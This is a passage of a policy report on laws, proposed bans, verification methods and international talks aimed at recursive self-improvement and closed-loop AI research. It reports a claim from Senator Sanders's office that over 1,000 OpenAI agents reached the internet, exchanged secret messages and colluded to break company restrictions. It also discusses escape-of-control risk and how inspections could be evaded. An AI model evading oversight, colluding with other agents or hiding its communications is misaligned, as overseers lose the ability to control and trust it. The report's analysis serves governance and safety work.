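A rule that applies only once a company releases a model may come too late to affect AI R&D automation, because the company can use the model for research as soon as it works. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI used models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that some recent serious incidents involved models that were not public.

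SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to others. A company could finish a model in January, use it for six months to build a better one, and release only the better one in July. It would never have to publish a report on the January model, even if it used that model for most of the work on the July one. The July report would have to describe the new model's intended uses and the assessment of its risks, but not how much of the model AI designed.

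The quarterly summaries partly close this gap in California. They would cover the January model from the start, if the company's assessments found anything to report. But if research doubles in speed, a company will make as much progress in the three months between summaries as it used to make in six.

The revenue test leaves another gap. Only large frontier developers have to send the summaries, and a company with no products may have too little revenue to count as one. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and devote all its compute to a closed loop without having to report on internal use. New York's original law would have covered such a company, because it defined large developers as those that spent more than $100 million on compute. The state dropped that test in March to match California's. California's Department of Technology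 must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, which gives the legislature a chance to adopt a spending test.

The laws also do not require human review to be meaningful. Bodkin and colleagues found no published rule, in law or company policy, that makes further development depend on staff showing that they understand what they are building. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when a person supervises and approves the result, even if that person could not explain it. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has described stages of AI adoption and said the company is at the third and "pushing toward 4". In the fourth stage, agents mostly start other agents, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

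Employees could report such a change to the authorities, but the law gives them limited protection. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who noticed that nobody was reading the training code any more might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a closed loop is not in itself a violation.

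## Proposed bans, their precedents, and how a breach could be detected

No law forbids a closed loop today, but legislators and campaigners drafted several proposals in 2025 and 2026 that would change this. Some would forbid AI that improves itself, and others would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, however it is built. None had become law by early December 2026.

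### What the proposals would forbid

The proposal aimed most directly at self-improvement comes from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, so it would in effect be a licensing scheme.

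*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence rather than a method of building it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written its rules.

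This definition is much wider than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI similarly, as AI that matches a well-educated adult across many abilities. A court might decide that the ban covers models already on sale, or read "broad range" so strictly that no current model qualifies. S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill, has a narrower definition that includes superhuman performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket. But that bill would set up a testing programme to inform Congress, not a ban.

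The British bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This test is hard to apply before the damage happens. *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a page by ControlAI, the campaign group that wrote the bill, explains that the bill would also restrict the precursors of superintelligence. These could include automated AI research, depending on how officials interpret the bill.

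The newest proposals are from California. On 7 December 2026 a state senator introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from the same day by Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker. The bill would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state would adjust the limit every quarter.

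The Future of Life Institute (2025), Aguirre's organisation, asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on AI that could escape human control, including systems that can improve or copy themselves. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the tests would be required before use, and not only before release, they would cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

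*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most restrictive proposal. It was written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal, since its training used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because better algorithms would soon allow more capable models to be trained under a fixed cap, the draft also restricts research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. This restriction would apply to a faster training method whether a person or a program found it, so officials would not need to decide how much of the work AI had done.

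Two other texts do not yet ban anything. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission support the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing before deployment. It also suggests exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. The Netherlands is the only signatory among the four places that could cut off the supply of advanced chips. In November, leaders reaffirmed a "common responsibility" for safe AI in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

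In the other text, an essay on pacing the frontier, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". Bodkin and colleagues cite the essay's proposal for capability checkpoints, which are levels of ability that would trigger conditions on further development. They also cite a plan by Lifland and colleagues to cap the compute used for capabilities research and make companies wait before using a new model for AI R&D. With a six-month wait, each round of self-improvement would take at least six months, however fast the AI worked.

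| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | A new federal agency, with auditors inside each frontier company | Khanna still planned to introduce it in late September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | A new cabinet-level department | Sponsors unveiled it in September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Criminal courts, through new offences | In Parliament since September 2026 |
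| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | The Office of Emergency Services would set the limits | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (US) | Independent testers would assess systems | Draft from a campaign group |
| MIRI's international agreement | An international technical body | Draft from a non-profit |
| Leaders' call | Possibly a new international institution | Political statement, open to further signatures |
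| Amodei's essay | Possibly on-site inspectors | One company chief's proposal |

The bills against superintelligence are unlikely to pass. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that British bills without government support rarely do. In the US, Sanders launched his bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Out-Law News, it was also unlikely to progress, because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured faster AI development. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to start again.

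Congress is also considering milder powers. Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If their bill passed, it might cancel California's limits before those limits took effect.

### Where routine engineering ends

The working group that Conitzer joined in October soon found that it needed a clearer definition of recursive self-improvement. Conitzer asks whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps, as they do now. He also asks about a process in which people only supply hardware and approve proposals they may not understand. A definition that requires no human involvement would miss this second case, but one loose enough to include it might also cover much of what AI companies do every day.

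An OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments that people direct (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). Khanna's summary, as Stan reports it, does not make clear whether his ban would apply to this work. OpenAI would have to stop or get approval if "recursively self-improve" includes any feedback from AI into the next model, but could continue if the phrase means a closed loop.

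*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) uses the stricter meaning, which requires AI to propose, implement, evaluate and integrate changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. This definition is clear, but token human approval would be enough to avoid the label.

A graded scheme avoids having one all-important line. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself"), a July 2026 commentary from China's Economic Observer newspaper, proposes five tiers:

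| What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated runs and saved logs |
| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, plus outside tests |
| Carries out most of the development process | Special licence and continuous audits |
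| Completes the full loop of self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and international assessment of every experiment |

AlphaEvolve's search for a faster Gemini kernel would probably fall in the second tier. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI development work in August, which would put Anthropic in the third tier or approaching the fourth. An official could check some of the differences between tiers by looking at an agent's permissions, which is easier than judging whether the agent is generally intelligent.

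The commentary also recommends dividing the loop so that one system proposes a change and another evaluates it. This would help against a biased evaluator, but only if the two systems were not copies of the same model.

Under Bonta and Becker's cap on compute, companies could reduce their reported share by attributing more experiments to people, because an experiment uses the same number of chips whether an agent or a person thought of it. A cap on the share also allows more compute for self-improvement as a company grows. With an illustrative cap of 5%, OpenAI could have used the equivalent of 87,000 H100s for self-improvement at the end of 2025, three times the number needed for the 100-day training run in the earlier example.

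Adjusting the cap every quarter makes sense because better algorithms make each chip more useful. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.32, every quarter. The state would then have to cut the cap by about 24% each quarter to keep its effect constant, even if the company bought no new chips.

A law that only requires companies to provide information can use a looser definition than a criminal ban, under which an ambiguous term could decide whether someone goes to prison. According to a summary from Representative George Whitesides's office, his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request a developer's own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind them. If one company counted a quick glance as review and another did not, officials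 could ask both to explain.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is trying to write guidance for developers. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. IST's approach therefore allows for thresholds that depend on how a company arranges its research as well as on a model's test scores. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

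Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard the same doubt when they interviewed 25 AI researchers. One rightly said that making a red line more concrete ties it less closely to the danger. Officials could easily enforce a rule against agents starting training runs larger than 10²⁴ FLOP, but a dangerous improvement might come from many smaller runs. A rule against "explosive progress" would describe the danger better, but officials could not apply it until that progress had already happened. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, but nearly all favoured measures that make companies more transparent.

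### What inspectors could check

A chip register is the easiest place to start. Most advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, so a government could require a record of each sale and transfer. The register would show who owned enough chips for a frontier training run. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and use power bills to look for large clusters of smuggled or undeclared chips.

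MIRI's draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires monitoring, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. Someone could evade the rule by linking many small clusters over the internet, so MIRI would also restrict research on training methods that do this.

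Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs and use them to prove to an inspector how each snapshot was produced. Repeating short stretches of the training would show whether the records were accurate.

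Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors chose *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a company with a million chips secretly used 29,000 of them. Then *f* is 0.029, and a sample of 100 chips would have about a 95% chance of catching the run. This assumes that the snapshots are genuine, that the company cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose, and that the run appears in the sampled period. Someone who could tamper with the chips could defeat the system, so it would need secure hardware. For this reason, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants governments to spend more on hardware verification.

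Even perfect records of computation would not reveal a closed loop, because they might prove which dataset and learning rule a company used to train a model, but not whether a person or an agent chose them. An inspector would also need the agents' logs, the history of code changes and the records of who approved those changes. Khanna's proposal to place auditors inside the companies would help. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive have also suggested on-site inspectors, according to Brakel.

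Companies may not know what their agents are doing. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Senator Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The statement argues for a ban, so its account is not neutral, but if it is right, a law that relied on companies to report breaches promptly would have failed in this case.

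Employees could report what official records leave out, and they may be the best source of evidence on whether reviewers read what they approve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes an international hotline and protection for whistleblowers, and the Future of Life Institute asked for an American whistleblower programme in 2025. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer employees will see it, and a company could restrict knowledge of a secret project to a handful of people.

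No inspector could check small searches on ordinary hardware. Conitzer gave a commercial AI system a single general instruction to train as large a language model as it could. It trained a small model from scratch without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried several changes with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it. A ban on all AI that trains AI would make Conitzer's experiment illegal, but officials would have almost no chance of discovering it and little reason to care.

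### Testing whether people understand the work

A human signature is easy to check but may mean very little. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, which test whether people at an AI company understand the research they are responsible for. An audit works like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis:

1. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a new training method or a completed experiment.
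2. The auditor studies it and then meets the people who directed it and accepted its results.
3. They explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, and be familiar with the main findings.
4. If the group fails, work on that contribution stops, along with any release that depends on it, until the group puts the problem right.
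5. Repeated failures cost the unit its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

No single person has to know everything, but someone must understand each important part. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. This concession is necessary, but it means people could pass the audit with little idea what the finished model will do.

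Audits could detect breaches that existing controls miss. A closed loop could satisfy a rule that requires a signature, but would probably fail an audit, because nobody could explain the changes. By the same random-sampling formula, if staff do not understand 10% of contributions, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those contributions. At 1%, it takes about 300 audits for the same chance. Auditors could concentrate on the most important changes, but they would then learn less about the rest.

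There is some evidence that developers' understanding of code is declining. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer still. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, so this is only a rough sign. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and saved no significant time on average. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

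Nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits work inside a frontier company. Staff might memorize AI-written explanations, or understand each change but not how the changes interact. A company would also have to accept real delays when its employees failed an audit. Still, an audit gives a practical meaning to "human review", which most of the proposed bans rely on but do not define.

### Biology, encryption and the NSA's request

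The best-known voluntary halt in science began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, about new methods for joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

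The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

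The Asilomar pause was easier to carry out than a pause on AI R&D automation would be. Few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, many depended on public grants, and a biologist could tell whether an experiment used a toxin gene. The pause lasted about seven months, and there was hardly a biotechnology industry to lose money from it. By contrast, Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Salvaggio. Asilomar is a better precedent for supervised use than for a permanent ban, because the scientists expected to resume their work.

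American controls on encryption lasted longer but achieved less. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only versions with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key by trying possible values on about 120 workstations for eight days. Browsers for American customers used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

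Encryption code spread despite US export restrictions. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and its supporters later exported the source code as printed books, which the rules allowed. Foreign programmers could also write their own software, and American companies complained of lost sales. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

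The controls did keep many foreign customers on weak encryption for years, but they also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys.

A ban on small search programs or on publishing ideas for self-improvement would face the same problems as the encryption rules. Anyone can copy the code, and an American court might treat a ban on publishing it as censorship. Frontier training needs thousands of physical chips, so the compute cap in MIRI's draft would be much easier to enforce than its limits on research.

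In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' models had helped to find weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they announced no pause.

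The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is particularly strong for cryptography, where people who know about a weakness can replace the faulty method, but weaker for a closed loop, because knowing how to build one does not defend anyone against what it produces.

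The NSA had to contact only two companies, which supports the view that officials can find the developers who matter. The request also shows the limits of voluntary measures, which developers can refuse. Berg's colleagues wanted their pause in 1974, and no rival laboratory then stood to gain billions of dollars by ignoring it.

### Arguments for a ban, for supervision and for neither

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and that a mistake could be permanent. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, argues in PoliticsHome that such a system would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Supervision that usually works may not be enough to guard against such a danger. If each generation of AI had a 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of 20 generations would escape would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or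 about 33%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the argument depends on whether a failure would be permanent. Conitzer thinks researchers lack even a clear framework for predicting the outcome. Self-improvement might produce a stronger version of today's AI, a system that builds and runs its own factories, or one whose aims people cannot understand at all. Some researchers hope AI will solve the control problem by automating safety research. Conitzer replies that people would first have to safely build the AI that does this research, and he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

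A ban that covered only superintelligence would also apply too late, because a company could automate its research, double the speed of that research and only then discover that it had built a forbidden system. The temporary pause in the Sanders bill and the licences in Khanna's bill would apply earlier, but both depend on agencies that do not exist.

One argument for allowing supervised use is that AI-assisted research can make chips cheaper, find faulty code and speed up work on safety. Ginns and colleagues believe companies may be able to oversee self-improvement in a way that keeps people in control. Supervision would also give officials evidence about how dangerous the process is, which they would not get if the work stopped or moved abroad. The Asilomar conference took this approach, though biologists already understood the methods for containing bacteria.

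Supervision needs someone with the power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The office of Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, says the maximum penalty for ignoring an emergency order would be $20 million a day. Renting the chips for the large research programme in the earlier example would cost about $14 million a day, so the maximum fine would more than double the cost of continuing.

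Anthropic's own draft bill sets a higher threshold. A court could block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Requiring an imminent threat would be a serious weakness in a law on closed loops. A model that designs its successor may cause no immediate harm, and the successor may not either, so a judge might have no grounds to act until several generations later.

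Others oppose both a ban and special supervision. Salvaggio considers recursive self-improvement speculative and connects the promise of an intelligence explosion to the AI investment boom. On this view, governments that build an agency around the idea would be treating a company's sales pitch as fact. New rules might also protect large companies, which can afford auditors and licences, from smaller competitors. And if shortages of compute or good ideas soon slow progress, the public would have paid for unnecessary controls.

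These objections are much stronger against permanent bans with long prison sentences than against requiring a few very large companies to report how much of their research AI does. If Salvaggio is right that the claims are exaggerated, the reported figures would help to show it.

### Whether the United States and China would join

A pause by American companies alone might not last. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind by public measures, and each government would worry that the other was using the pause to catch up. In terms of Conitzer's game, inspections matter most if each side would hold back as long as the other did.

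Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have bought more than four fifths of the world's AI compute since 2022. An agreement between them would therefore cover most AI chips, including those of nearly all the leading developers. Neither country signed the leaders' call in September, but scientists from both had already agreed on a stricter limit. At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, they declared that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

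The US and Chinese governments have moved more slowly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

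The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The promise also concerns weapons, not AI research.

Chinese and American leaders could both accept "human control" while their companies automated nearly all their research. The phrase would begin to restrict a closed loop only if both governments agreed on what a person must understand before approving a change, and let inspectors check. Each side would fear that foreign inspectors might steal its methods. Counting chips would be an easier first step because it reveals less than reading research logs.

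American policy also includes conflicting measures. Khanna's plan, for example, includes both enforceable agreements and targeted export controls against China. The controls give the United States something to offer in negotiations, but they also give China a reason to hide chips, and a chip register works only if neither side hides them.
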